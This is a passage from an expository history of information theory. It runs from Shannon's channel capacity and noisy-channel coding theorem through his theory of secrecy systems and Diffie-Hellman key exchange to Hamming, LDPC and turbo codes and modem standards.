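Shannon first had to decide how much information a message contains when noise has made part of it wrong. He supposed that a sender transmits 1,000 random binary digits a second and that noise changes one in a hundred. Fewer than 990 bits of information a second get through, because the receiver doesn't know which ten digits are wrong. Simply subtracting the errors would also fail for a line so noisy that the received digits had nothing to do with the ones sent. Half the digits would still be right by chance, so this method would give a rate of 500 bits a second, even though the receiver could do as well by tossing a coin.

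Shannon subtracted the receiver's remaining uncertainty from the 1,000 bits sent each second. After seeing a received digit, the receiver is 99% sure what was sent, which leaves an entropy of 0.081 bits. Over 1,000 digits this adds up to 81 bits, so 919 bits a second get through. Shannon justified the subtraction by imagining an observer who sees both what was sent and what was received, and who sends corrections over a separate line. He proved that the observer needs a line of at least 81 bits a second to correct virtually all the errors, and that a line of 81 bits a second is enough.

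If X is what the sender transmits and Y is what the receiver gets, the quantity that remains after this subtraction is

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y),

where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X for someone who knows Y. Shannon called it the rate of transmission, and it is now known as mutual information. It works equally well the other way round, as H(Y) − H(Y|X), the variety in what arrives minus the part of that variety that is only noise. The answer is the same in both directions, which often helps with calculations, because the noise may be easier to describe than the receiver's doubts.

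Mutual information depends on how the sender uses the channel as well as on the channel itself. The paper gives the example of a channel with three symbols. Noise never affects the first, but it sometimes changes the second into the third or the third into the second. If each of those two is changed 10% of the time, the sender does best to use the first symbol for 41% of transmissions and each of the others for about 30%, which gets 1.29 bits through per symbol. The capacity C of a channel is the highest mutual information the sender can achieve by choosing how often to use each symbol.

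For a line that flips one binary digit in ten, the best choice is to send 0 and 1 equally often. The receiver's remaining uncertainty is the entropy of a 90-to-10 bet, which is the same 0.469 bits as for the loaded coin. The capacity is therefore

C = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits per digit sent.

Repeating each digit does much worse. Sending three copies and taking a majority vote lowers the speed to 0.333 bits per digit sent and still leaves 2.8% of the message wrong. In his textbook *Information Theory, Inference, and Learning Algorithms*, MacKay imagines a disk drive this unreliable. A drive reliable enough to read and write a gigabyte a day for ten years would need an error rate of about 10⁻¹⁵. Reaching that rate by repetition would take about sixty such drives, each storing a copy of the data. Because the capacity is 0.531, two such drives are enough in principle, given the right code.

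That last claim was surprising because, as Shannon wrote, one would expect the speed to fall to zero along with the error rate, as it does with repetition. His noisy-channel coding theorem shows that better codes avoid this. Some code can make errors as rare as anyone likes at any rate below C, but no code can do so above C.

### Why a random code works

Shannon's proof is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose the sender on the 10% line wants to deliver messages of 5,000 binary digits and encodes each as a block of 10,000 digits. The rate is 0.5 bits per digit sent, slightly below the capacity of 0.531. For each of the 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible messages, the sender tosses a fair coin 10,000 times and records the result as that message's codeword. The receiver gets a copy of the list. The list is too long for anyone to write out, but that doesn't matter yet.

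As with the loaded coin, the total number of digits that noise flips in a block is very predictable, even though nobody can predict whether it will flip a particular digit. Noise flips about 1,000 digits in a block of 10,000, and more than 1,090 in only about one block in 700. The receiver can therefore search the list for codewords that differ from the received block in at most 1,090 places. The codeword that was sent will almost always be among them. If there are no others, the receiver has the message.

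A wrong codeword could pass only by coincidence. Of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks, no more than about 2⁴⁹⁶⁹ lie within 1,090 flips of the one that arrived. Each wrong codeword was chosen by coin tosses unconnected with the block that arrived, so the chance that it falls within this range is at most 2⁴⁹⁶⁹ ÷ 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁵⁰³¹. There are fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ wrong codewords, so the chance that any of them passes is below 2⁻³¹, about one in two billion. Nearly all failures come from unusually noisy blocks, so the receiver fails about once in 700 blocks and otherwise recovers all 5,000 digits. Sending the message three times would take 15,000 digits and leave about 140 errors in the message.

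Longer blocks make the noise more predictable. Suppose 50,000-digit messages are sent in blocks of 100,000, which keeps the rate the same. The receiver can allow for the same proportion of flips, now 10,900, and the noise exceeds this less than once in a billion billion blocks. The chance that a wrong codeword passes also shrinks, to 2⁻³¹¹. At rates closer to capacity, the blocks have to be longer because there is a smaller gap between the typical proportion of flips and the proportion at which wrong codewords begin to pass. Every rate below capacity leaves some gap, so a long enough block can make both failures rare.

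All these failure rates are averages over every list that the coin tosses might have produced. Some lists are terrible, such as one that gives every message the same codeword. But numbers can't all be above their own average, so at least one list fails no more often than the average. This completes the proof that a good code exists, although it doesn't identify one. Shannon noticed that he had proved more than he needed. Failure rates can't be negative, so at most a tenth of the lists can fail at more than ten times the average rate. If the average is tiny, nearly all the lists are good.

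Faster rates fail because they require too many codewords. Noise typically turns one codeword into any of about 2⁴⁶⁹⁰ received blocks. The receiver can tell codewords apart only if these groups of blocks hardly overlap, and the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible blocks have room for about 2⁵³¹⁰ such groups. The exponent 5,310 is the capacity, 0.531 bits per digit, times 10,000 digits. If the sender uses 6,000-digit messages instead, a typical received block will fit about 2⁶⁹⁰ different messages equally well. A better arrangement of the codewords wouldn't prevent this.

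In the paper's general argument, a sender who transmits faster than capacity leaves the receiver with uncertainty at least as large as the excess, here 690 bits per block. Otherwise the mutual information would exceed C, which is by definition its maximum. The sender has some choice about where the loss falls and can, for instance, discard the excess and send the rest almost perfectly.

The capacity also doesn't depend on how many errors the user is willing to accept. Shannon's Theorem 12 gives the same limiting rate for a user who tolerates a failure in every tenth block and one who tolerates a failure only in every millionth. The stricter user needs longer blocks, whereas reducing errors by repetition would lower the rate.

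### The capacity of a telephone line

A telephone line carries a continuously varying current, which Shannon turned into a list of numbers using the sampling theorem. If a signal contains no frequencies above W hertz, measurements taken 2W times a second determine it completely. In *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, Shannon (1949) treated the theorem as common knowledge among engineers, although he thought nobody had stated it explicitly in their literature. He used it to represent communication geometrically.

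A signal described by n measurements can be treated as one point in a space of n dimensions, just as three numbers fix a point in ordinary space. An hour of television with a bandwidth of 5 million hertz is a point in a space of 36 billion dimensions. Distances still make sense in such a space. The square of a signal's distance from the centre is n times its average power, and noise moves the point a distance that depends on the power of the noise.

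This picture removes the difficulty that Tuller and the others had with thermal noise, which can be very large in any single measurement. A 3,000-hertz line gives 6,000 measurements a second, and over one second the average power of the noise will almost always be within about 5% of its long-run value N. The noise therefore moves the point a nearly fixed distance, √(nN), in an unpredictable direction, so each signal needs its own ball of about that radius.

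Now suppose the sender's average power is P. The received signal has average power P + N, and its point lies in a large ball of radius about √(n(P + N)). In n dimensions the volume of a ball grows as the nth power of its radius, so the number of small balls that fit inside the large one is at most about

(√(P + N) ÷ √N)ⁿ = (1 + P/N)^(n/2).

The logarithm of this number is (n/2) log₂(1 + P/N) bits. One second contains n = 2W measurements, so the capacity is

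C = W log₂(1 + P/N) bits a second.

Counting balls shows only that no sender can do better. To show that a sender can get this close, Shannon again used random codes. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, he described a system in which each codeword is a recorded stretch of random noise, and the receiver picks the recording that differs least from what arrived. The best signals for such a line look like noise. In his formal derivation, Shannon subtracted the entropy of the noise from that of the received signal. He used the fact that white noise, which is spread evenly over all the frequencies in the band, has the highest entropy of any signal with a given power.

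For a telephone line with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a signal 1,000 times as powerful as the noise, the formula gives

C = 3,000 × log₂ 1,001 ≈ 29,900 bits a second.

The line can carry 6,000 independent pulses a second, so simple on-or-off pulses would use about a fifth of its capacity. But the line could never carry the 56,000 binary digits a second that pulse-code modulation used for one conversation.

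The formula also shows how much a wider band can do against noise, a question Armstrong's radio had raised. If the telephone company doubled the bandwidth to 6,000 hertz, it could keep the same capacity with a signal-to-noise ratio of about 31 instead of 1,000. Even though the wider band lets in twice as much noise, the sender would need only about a sixteenth of the original power. Stronger signals are a poor substitute for bandwidth, since doubling the power on the original line adds only about 3,000 bits a second.

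Any system that makes full use of a wider band will work well up to a certain amount of noise and then fail abruptly. Engineers already knew this behaviour from pulse-code modulation, and Shannon explained it with a drawing of a line folded back and forth across a square. The message is a position along the line, and the sender transmits the corresponding point in the square. The more tightly the line is folded, the longer it can be, and the less a small displacement changes the message. But when the noise is large enough to push a point onto the neighbouring fold, the receiver reads a position on a completely different part of the line.

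### What made the theory general

For these results, Shannon needed only the probabilities of the source's messages and the probability of each channel output given each input. He didn't need to know whether the channel was a copper pair or a radio beam, how the equipment worked, or what people were talking about. Anything with such input-output probabilities is a channel in his sense, whether or not it is a telephone line. MacKay's examples include the radio link from the Galileo spacecraft near Jupiter, a disk drive, and a dividing cell. The disk drive sends data to a later time instead of another place, and the cell passes DNA to its daughter cells with occasional mutations.

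The theory makes the large assumption that the engineer knows the source's probabilities and that they stay the same. Shannon mostly assumed that any sufficiently long stretch of a source's output is representative of the whole, a property called ergodicity. Suppose a line carries random digits all day on one day in five and plain English on the other four. No single day is representative, and a line with just enough capacity for the average day would be too slow on the days with random digits. The theory also assumes that the noise is random and that the receiver knows the code in advance.

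Some of the formulas need further assumptions. The capacity formula C = W log₂(1 + P/N) holds when the noise is white thermal noise and the transmitter's average power is limited. For other kinds of noise, Shannon could give only upper and lower bounds on the capacity, though these were usually close together. When peak power was limited instead, which he acknowledged was the real restriction on some transmitters, he again had only bounds and approximations.

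He also had to take some account of the destination. Speech varies continuously, and reproducing it exactly would take infinitely many digits, so somebody has to decide which errors matter. In the last part of *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Shannon let the user supply a measure of how bad it is to receive one thing when the sender meant another. It might be the average squared difference between two currents, or the proportion of words a listener gets wrong. For a given measure and tolerance, the source has a definite rate in bits a second, and a channel can carry it to that standard if its capacity is at least as high. For example, a source that resembles white noise, with a bandwidth of 3,000 hertz and a permitted error of a thousandth of its power, has a rate of about 29,900 bits a second, just within the capacity of the telephone line above. Shannon admitted he couldn't write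 down the measure for human hearing, though he thought enough experiments could determine it. He had worked out rates in only a few very simple cases.

The coding theorem did not give engineers a code they could use. Shannon wrote that following the method of his proof was "generally impractical", and he knew of no explicit series of codes that approached the limit, except in trivial or special cases. He suspected that such codes were hard to find because a good code has to resemble a random sequence, and random sequences are hard to construct by rule. In the example with blocks of 10,000 digits, the receiver would have to compare each block with 2⁵⁰⁰⁰ codewords, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2²⁶⁶).

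The theorem sets no limit on delay either. Shannon proved that errors become rare as blocks get longer, but he gave no general formula for how long the blocks have to be. On a line that sends 6,000 digits a second, a block of 10,000 digits takes 1.7 seconds to send and a block of 100,000 takes 17. Such delays are acceptable for a telegram, but they would soon cause two people on the telephone to talk over each other.

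## What did cryptography add to the theory?

A cipher, unlike noise on a telephone line, disturbs a message deliberately, so that an eavesdropper can't recover the original. Shannon worked out a theory of ciphers in his classified 1945 report, *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, whose circulation list included Nyquist, Hartley, Bode and Pierce. He published most of it in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). Both works apply entropy to a problem that a theory of telephone lines leaves out, which is how to stop an intelligent adversary from reading a message.

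### The codebreaker as a receiver

The sender and receiver agree on a key beforehand. The key selects one of many ways to scramble a message, and the receiver uses it to unscramble the result, the cryptogram. An enemy who intercepts the cryptogram knows which keys are possible but not which one the sender used. Some messages now look more likely to the enemy than before, and others less. Shannon called the enemy's average remaining uncertainty about the message the equivocation. The same quantity, H(X|Y), measures how uncertain a listener on a noisy telephone line is about what was sent, and in 1949 Shannon wrote that to a codebreaker a cipher is "almost identical with a noisy communication system".

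Shannon tried this on a simple cipher that shifts every letter the same number of places along the alphabet and so has only 26 keys. He opened a book at random and put his pencil down inside the word "increases", so the message began CREAS. The enemy learns nothing from one letter of the cryptogram, since it could stand for any letter. After three letters, four readings were still plausible. After four letters there were two, and after five, only the right one remained.

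Unlike noise, a fixed key adds uncertainty only once, however long the message. On a line that flips one digit in ten, each further digit adds 0.469 bits to the receiver's uncertainty. With a fixed key, an eavesdropper who intercepts enough text can usually resolve the uncertainty.

An engineer can measure thermal noise once and expect the same noise next year, but in a cipher the designer chooses the disturbance and the codebreaker responds to it. Shannon compared cipher design to a game with two moves. The designer picks a system, then the codebreaker learns which one it is and picks an attack. The score is the average work that the attack takes. The designer therefore has to plan for the best possible attack, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Many ciphers had resisted every known method until somebody invented a new one that broke them.

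### What perfect secrecy costs

Shannon defined perfect secrecy by what the enemy learns from an interception. A cipher is perfectly secret if every message is exactly as likely, to the enemy, after the interception as before.

Suppose the only possible messages are "yes" and "no", and the enemy thinks "yes" is 90% likely. The sender and receiver have secretly tossed a fair coin. Heads means that 0 stands for yes and 1 for no, and tails reverses this. The enemy intercepts a 0. The chance of a yes with heads is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the chance of a no with tails is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so "yes" is still 90% likely. If the coin were biased to land heads three times in four, these chances would be 0.675 and 0.025, and the enemy could raise the estimate to 96%.

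Suppose the sender adds a third message, "wait", but still has only two keys. Each key decrypts the intercepted cryptogram to a single message, so two keys can yield at most two of the three messages, and the enemy can rule out at least one. Perfect secrecy therefore requires at least as many keys as messages.

The same argument works with entropy. Write M for the message, K for the key and E for the cryptogram. Then

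H(M) = H(M|E) ≤ H(K|E) ≤ H(K).

Under perfect secrecy, the cryptogram leaves the enemy's uncertainty about the message unchanged. Anyone who has the cryptogram and learns the key also knows the message, so an enemy with the cryptogram can't be less certain of the message than of the key. Because extra information never increases uncertainty on average, seeing the cryptogram can't increase the enemy's average uncertainty about the key. The key must therefore have at least as much entropy as the message.

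The one-time pad meets this bound. It adds a random key to the message as SIGSALY did, but with letters numbered from 0 to 25 instead of six speech levels. The key is as long as the message, and the sender uses it only once. The key QXCV turns the message HOLD into XLNY, and the key SDWU turns FIRE into XLNY too. Every other four-letter message also has exactly one key that produces XLNY, so the enemy learns only the length of the message. Each key letter has log₂ 26 = 4.7 bits of entropy, the most that a message letter can have.

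Real messages usually contain less information than their length allows, so the sender can save key by compressing them first. Ten thousand independent answers that are each 90% likely to be yes compress to about 4,700 bits, like tosses of the loaded coin, so a key of about 4,700 bits is enough to hide them. Shannon showed that, in the long run, one bit of key can hide at most one bit of information. He thought perfect systems were suitable for the highest levels of command, or where there were few possible messages, but they needed too much key for heavy traffic.

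### How many letters give the key away

Most ciphers reuse a short key, and redundancy makes them solvable. Shannon estimated that English is 50% redundant, so about 2.3 of the 4.7 bits a letter could carry are redundant and the other 2.4 are information.

In a simple substitution cipher, each letter of the alphabet has a fixed substitute. The key is a rearrangement of the alphabet, and there are 26! of these, about 4 × 10²⁶. If all are equally likely, the key has log₂(26!) ≈ 88 bits of entropy. Suppose a codebreaker tries a wrong key on N letters of cryptogram and gets what is in effect a random string. There are 2^(4.7N) strings of that length, but only about 2^(2.4N) of them are reasonable English, so the wrong key produces English with a probability of about 2^(−2.3N). The expected number of wrong keys that produce English is then about

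2^(88 − 2.3N).

With a key entropy of 88 bits and a redundancy of 2.3 bits per letter, the expected number of false solutions falls below one when the ciphertext is longer than 88 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 38 letters. Shannon called the length at which only one solution remains the unicity distance. In general it is about H(K)/D, where H(K) is the entropy of the key and D is the redundancy per letter.

Shannon's calculation for ciphers closely resembles his proof about random codes. A telephone engineer wants no wrong codeword to fit the received signal, while a cipher's designer wants as many wrong keys as possible to fit the intercepted message. In both cases Shannon averaged over randomly built systems instead of analysing a particular one. The argument about ciphers was already in the 1945 report.

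The estimate of 38 letters is too high for simple substitution, because a short message doesn't use the whole key. A passage of 27 letters typically contains about 14 different ones, and the substitutes for the other 12 make no difference. So only about 60 of the key's 88 bits count, which lowers the estimate to 26 letters. Shannon made a small further correction for the beginning of the message and got about 27. This agreed with experiment. Messages of 30 letters nearly always had a single solution, while for messages of 20 it was usually easy to find several. A common shortcut is to divide the full 88 bits by 3.2 bits per letter, a later and higher estimate of the redundancy of English, which gives 28 letters. The shortcut ignores the unused part of the key, so its closeness to Shannon's figure is partly luck.

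The unicity distance also gives a test for doubtful solutions. Enthusiasts had claimed to find hidden messages in Shakespeare that proved Francis Bacon wrote the plays. Shannon advised distrusting any solution based on less text than the unicity distance, because a determined reader could find others just as good.

Ciphers also provided evidence about the redundancy of English. A running-key cipher uses a passage from a book as its key, and codebreakers can usually recover both the message and the passage. Each letter of the cryptogram carries at most 4.7 bits but determines two letters of English, so English carries at most 2.35 bits per letter and is at least 50% redundant. In *A Mathematical Theory of Cryptography*, Shannon suggested that a spy could defeat this attack by adding together passages from about four books. He also remarked that James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* would be relatively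 easy to encipher, since a reader can hardly guess even one missing letter. Nyquist had looked at some of these questions in a May 1944 memorandum on how redundancy affects ciphers.

### An enemy who knows the system

Shannon assumed throughout that the enemy knows how the cipher works and how likely the sender is to choose each key, but not which key was chosen. Cryptographers usually made this assumption already. It is pessimistic, but he argued that it is realistic because an enemy will eventually learn the system from spies, prisoners or captured equipment.

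Assuming that only the key is secret also made a general theory possible. If secrecy depended on what a particular enemy knew about a particular machine, little could be proved in general. Under this assumption, the enemy's uncertainty can be measured for any cipher as H(K), the entropy of the key. Shannon could also treat uncertainty about which system was in use as part of the key. If the enemy thinks that three types of cipher are equally likely, this adds log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits, which is very little compared with the key's 88 bits.

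For the theorems on perfect secrecy and unicity distance, Shannon assumed that the enemy had unlimited time and staff. He didn't have to predict how codebreakers would adapt, because a brilliant codebreaker would end up with the same probabilities for the possible messages as a dull one who tried every key.

The drawback is that the theory then doesn't distinguish a cipher that can be broken in an afternoon from one that would take centuries. Shannon calculated that a machine trying one substitution key every microsecond would need about 3 trillion years to find the right one. People can still solve these ciphers with pencil and paper because they can test one part of the key at a time. A test that rules out half the remaining keys gives one bit of information, so 88 such tests would be enough. Counting the letters in a 200-letter cryptogram cuts the number of possible keys by a factor of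 about 10¹².

In the last part of the 1949 paper, Shannon discussed ciphers that can be broken in principle but take too much work to break. He recommended making each letter of the cryptogram depend on much of the key in a complicated way, so that a codebreaker couldn't test the key in pieces. He also suggested designing a cipher so that breaking it would require solving a problem already known to be laborious. But he admitted that he could not define these ideas precisely enough to prove theorems about them.

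### Limiting the enemy's computing power

By the 1970s, computer scientists were developing a theory of how much work a problem takes, and businesses wanted to exchange private messages over computer networks. Shannon's model assumed a safe way to deliver the key, which is reasonable for an embassy with couriers. But a network of 1,000 users has 499,500 pairs who might want to talk privately, and many of them have never met.

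Diffie and Hellman (1976), in *New Directions in Cryptography*, called a system unconditionally secure if it resists an enemy with unlimited computing power, and computationally secure if breaking it is possible but would take far too much computation. They aimed for the second kind and proposed a way for two strangers to agree on a key while an eavesdropper hears everything they say.

It works with remainders. Suppose everyone knows the prime number 11 and the base 2. Alice secretly picks 3, calculates 2³ = 8 and announces 8. Bob secretly picks 9, calculates 2⁹ = 512, which leaves a remainder of 6 on division by 11, and announces 6. Alice raises Bob's 6 to her secret power, 3, and gets 216, which leaves a remainder of 7. Bob raises Alice's 8 to his secret power, 9, and also gets a remainder of 7, because both have in effect calculated 2²⁷. They can now use 7 as their key.

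The obvious way for an eavesdropper to find the key is to work out which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 8. With numbers this small, that takes a few seconds. With a prime 200 binary digits long, Alice and Bob need at most 400 multiplications for each power, while the best method Diffie and Hellman knew would take the eavesdropper about 2¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰, operations. Mathematicians have since found faster methods, and modern systems use much longer primes.

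This exchange hides nothing by Shannon's measure. Alice's public 8 determines her secret 3, so the eavesdropper's equivocation is zero, and anyone with unlimited computing power could find the secret by trying every possibility. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that the same is true of every system with public keys. Shannon's theorem still held, but they no longer sought the kind of secrecy it was about. J. S. Joel, an early reviewer quoted on the web page *Some Quotes*, "was unconvinced" by their techniques.

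The weaker definition allowed things that the stronger one rules out, such as digital signatures. If a person keeps a scrambling key secret and publishes the matching unscrambling key, anyone can check that a message came from that person, but nobody else can feasibly forge one. An enemy with unlimited computing power could work out the secret key and forge any signature. In 1976 Diffie and Hellman described what such a system would have to do but had no practical example, and finding one became a research problem for others.

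Diffie and Hellman gave up the kind of proof Shannon had for the one-time pad, which will hold whatever codebreakers invent. They could not prove that finding the secret powers is hard, or that an eavesdropper has to find them to get the key. Proving that even one cipher of this kind is secure would also settle P versus NP, one of the largest open questions in computer science, which is whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve. A codebreaker who guesses a key can check it quickly, so if the answer is yes, there is also a quick way to find the key.

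## How long did the theory take to help engineers?

Shannon's 1948 paper immediately gave engineers a limit to measure their designs against, but codes that came close to it took another 45 years. Pierce thought the theory clarified the communication engineer's problem about as much as anything could. Yet Forney, then at the Codex Corporation, wrote in 1970 that coding theory had been of little practical use before the space age. One reason he gave was that Shannon's proof didn't show how to build a good code.

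The limit was useful even without the codes. A radio link that sends each binary digit as a separate pulse, with no code, needs about 13 times the theoretical minimum power to keep errors to one digit in 100,000, according to figures that Costello and Forney (2006) give in *Channel Coding*, their history of the search for good codes. Engineers express this ratio as 11.2 decibels (dB), on a scale where 3 dB is a factor of about 2 and 10 dB is a factor of 10. A designer whose code saves 3 dB therefore knows that at most 8.2 dB more can be saved, and that any claim to save 15 dB is wrong.

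### Hamming's code

The first well-known error-correcting code came from a problem with relay failures in computers. Bell Labs had built two relay computers, with 8,900 relays between them, for the Aberdeen Proving Ground, an American army test site. *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes* (Hamming, 1950) reports two or three relay failures a day. The machines checked for errors, so a failure didn't produce a wrong answer, but it frequently stopped the calculation. At night and on weekends, nobody was there to restart them. Richard Hamming, a colleague of Shannon's, wanted a code that would let a machine correct an error and continue.

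A machine can detect a single error by adding one digit to each block so that the number of 1s is always even. This is a parity check. If one digit changes, the number of 1s becomes odd, but the machine can't tell which digit changed. Hamming's solution was to use several overlapping checks. In his seven-digit code, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check digits:

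| Position of check digit | Positions that must hold an even number of 1s |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 |

To store 1011, the machine puts those digits in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7. Positions 3, 5 and 7 hold two 1s, so position 1 gets a 0. Positions 3, 6 and 7 hold three 1s, so position 2 gets a 1. Positions 5, 6 and 7 hold two 1s, so position 4 gets a 0. The whole block is 0110011.

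If a relay fails and the 1 in position 6 becomes a 0, the result is 0110001. The first group still has two 1s, but the second now has three and the third has one, so the checks in positions 2 and 4 fail. Adding those positions gives 6, the position of the error. This works for any single error, because each number from 1 to 7 is the sum of a different combination of 1, 2 and 4, and each position belongs to the groups that make up its sum. The three checks have eight possible outcomes, and the code uses all of them, one for each position and one for "no error".

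The code fails when a block has two or more errors. This hardly matters with relays that fail once in two or three million operations, but it matters on a noisy line. If noise flips one digit in 100, about one block in 500 has two or more errors. Four unprotected digits would contain an error about once in 25 times, so the code helps a great deal. But it carries only 4/7, or 0.57, bits per digit sent. The capacity of this line is 0.92, so a better code could send data 60% faster with fewer errors.

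### Doob's objections

Some mathematicians doubted that Shannon had a proper theory. Joseph Doob, a leading American expert on probability, reviewed the 1948 paper for other mathematicians, and the American Mathematical Society's *Happy Birthday, Claude Shannon* (2016) reprints his review. Most of the review is a fair summary, but Doob found the discussion suggestive rather than mathematical and added that "it is not always clear that the author's mathematical intentions are honorable".

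He had some grounds for this. For example, Shannon had claimed that the bell curve has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given spread, without making clear which distributions he was comparing. Others later filled such gaps. In 1973, Pierce acknowledged that their work was more rigorous, but he still thought that Shannon's original theorems mattered most.

Doob's later complaint was harder to dismiss. In *Editorial*, a guest piece for the information theorists' own journal, Doob (1959) remarked on how few theoretical results there were. He found it even stranger that work on the foundations seemed to have no effect on the applications, and he wondered whether people needed more than a shared intuitive idea of "information". He was largely right about the applications at the time. But Peter Elias had already proved in 1955 that codes made entirely of parity checks, like Hamming's,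 perform as well on average as random ones. Engineers came to rely on this result because it let them search only among codes that are easy to transmit, and practically every code in use today is of this kind.

### How iterative decoding works

Decoding remained the obstacle, because a receiver still couldn't compare each block with every possible codeword. In *Low-Density Parity-Check Codes* (1963), Robert Gallager imagined an engineer responding to Shannon's theorem with "Splendid", and then asking how to build the equipment. Gallager had been Elias's student at MIT, and the book grew out of his 1960 dissertation.

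In his codes, each check covers only a few digits and each digit belongs to only a few checks, however long the block is, so the receiver can correct a long block in many small steps. In the simpler of his two methods, the receiver first decides whether each digit is a 0 or a 1. It then flips every digit that belongs to more than a certain number of failed checks, runs the checks again, and repeats until they all pass.

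The better method tracks how doubtful each digit is. Suppose a check covers digits A, B and C, which must include an even number of 1s. A's pulse arrived badly distorted, and judging by the pulse alone, A is 60% likely to be a 1. B and C are clearer, each 90% likely to be a 0. The chance that B and C are equal is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and if they are equal, A must be 0. So the check gives odds of 82 to 18 in favour of a 0, while the pulse gives odds of 40 to 60. Multiplying the two gives about 3 to 1, so A is now 75% likely to be a 0. A second check, covering A and two other digits as clear as B and C, would raise this to 93%.

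The receiver does this for every digit in the block and then starts again with the new probabilities. Because A is now fairly certain, the receiver can use it to help settle doubtful digits in A's other checks. Each time the receiver uses A in a check, it leaves out what that check contributed to A's probability earlier. Otherwise it would count the evidence from B and C again.

The work per digit in each round doesn't depend on the length of the block. Gallager expected the number of rounds to grow only with the logarithm of the length. He acknowledged that his codes could not quite reach capacity, and he couldn't prove how rarely the decoder would fail. He tested the decoder by simulation on an IBM 7090, but computer time was so limited that he tried only channels noisy enough to cause more than one decoding error in 10,000.

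Costello and Forney say that these codes were much too complex for the electronics of the 1960s and 1970s. The Codex Corporation, founded in 1962 around the inventions of Gallager and James Massey, never seriously considered building them. Costello and Forney find it harder to explain why almost everyone kept ignoring the codes until the mid-1990s, long after electronics could handle them.

### "Coding is dead"

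In April 1971, at a workshop in Florida, the coding theorist Ned Weldon gave a talk that people remember as "coding is dead". He complained that he and his colleagues were a small, inbred group who had lost touch with reality, and illustrated this with a slide of rats that psychologists had kept penned up together. Irwin Jacobs stood up in the back row, held up an integrated circuit and said it was the future of coding.

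Costello and Forney think both men were right. Weldon's complaint fitted the algebraic codes that had dominated research in the 1960s. Their designers, like Hamming, wanted to guarantee that the receiver could correct any pattern of up to a certain number of errors. But a code can come close to capacity without such a guarantee if the patterns it can't correct are rare enough. The usual decoders also began by rounding every pulse to a 0 or a 1, which discards information about which digits are doubtful and loses 2 to 3 dB. Algebraic codes were nevertheless very good at correcting bursts of errors, and the 1980 compact disc standard used two such codes.

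Jacobs was right that cheap circuits would make elaborate decoders practical. In 1967 Andrew Viterbi devised a decoding method as a step in proving a theorem. Jerry Heller, at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, realised that it was practical for short codes and could save about 6 dB. Linkabit, which Jacobs and Viterbi had helped found, soon built a decoder that filled a rack. By about 1975 the company had put the method on a chip.

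Space agencies were the first to use the most powerful codes. A distant spacecraft has little power and plenty of bandwidth, and the large decoder can stay on Earth. Reducing the power needed by even a fraction of a decibel was worth a lot of money. The table gives the power savings that Costello and Forney report, compared with uncoded pulses. The permitted error rates differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

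| Mission or standard | Permitted errors | Saving | Reduction in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneer 9, 1968 | 5 in 1,000 | 3.3 dB | 2.1 times |
| Mariner, 1969 | 5 in 1,000 | 2.2 dB | 1.7 times |
| NASA standard, 1970s | 1 in 100,000 | 7.3 dB | 5.4 times |
| Galileo, about 1992 | 2 in 10 million | 10.2 dB | 10 times |

The NASA standard put one code inside another. Viterbi's method decoded the inner code, and an algebraic outer code corrected the bursts of errors that the inner decoder left. The combination was within about 2.5 dB of the limit. When Galileo's main antenna failed to open on the way to Jupiter, engineers reprogrammed the spacecraft's computers with a stronger code of the same type.

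### Turbo codes and the return of Gallager's codes

In 1993 Berrou, Glavieux and Thitimajshima presented turbo codes at a conference in Geneva. One code came within about 0.7 dB of Shannon's limit with one error per 100,000 digits, so it used only about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum. Decoding it took about as much work as decoding NASA's standard code. Many experts thought the inventors must have made a 3 dB mistake, but other laboratories confirmed the result within a year.

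A turbo encoder sends the data with two sets of check digits, one calculated from the data in their original order and the other from the same data shuffled. The receiver has a simple decoder for each set. The first decoder works out a probability for every data digit and passes its new evidence to the second, which improves the probabilities and passes its own new evidence back. As in Gallager's method, neither decoder gets its own evidence back as if it were new. The shuffling scatters any cluster of doubtful digits, so digits that are hard for one decoder are often easier for the other. The name comes from the turbocharger, which feeds an engine's exhaust back to boost its power.

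The invention began with practical engineering. Alain Glavieux had suggested that his colleague Claude Berrou, a professor of chip design, put an existing decoder on a chip. While studying it, Berrou came across a remark that such decoders act as a kind of amplifier for the signal-to-noise ratio, and he wondered whether running the signal through repeatedly would amplify the ratio further. Shannon's theory also had an influence, through Gérard Battail, whose work had inspired both men. Battail had long argued that good codes should look random, as they do in Shannon's proof.

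Some codewords in a turbo code differ in only a few digits, so once the error rate falls below about one in 100,000, extra signal power reduces errors much less.

David MacKay at Cambridge and Daniel Spielman at MIT soon rediscovered codes like Gallager's. Researchers then improved them by letting some digits take part in many more checks than others. In a simulation, one such code came within 0.04 dB of the limit, which means it needed less than 1% more power than the minimum. Each block had ten million digits and would take 28 minutes to send on a line that carries 6,000 digits a second.

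### Modems and mobile phones

As early as the 1960s, an experimental system mentioned by Gallager used coding to send about 7,500 bits a second over a telephone circuit, compared with 1,200 or 2,400 without coding. The system needed a return link from the receiver, however, and international modem standards didn't include coding until 1986.

A telephone line has no spare bandwidth for check digits. Gottfried Ungerboeck's solution, published in 1982, gave each transmitted symbol more possible values. For example, a symbol with 32 possible values instead of 16 carries one more binary digit, which the sender can use for checking. The V.32 modem of 1986 used such a code to send 9,600 bits a second. V.34 reached 28,800 in 1994 and later 33,600.

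Costello and Forney put an uncoded modem about 8.5 dB from Shannon's limit. V.34's code recovered about 4 dB of this, and a more efficient choice of signals recovered another 0.8 dB. That left a gap of 3.7 dB, at which the fastest V.34 modem used roughly nine-tenths of the line's capacity. Its successor, V.90 (1998), was faster without any code because it let users send data directly over the digital part of the telephone network. This changed the channel, so the limit for the old one no longer applied.

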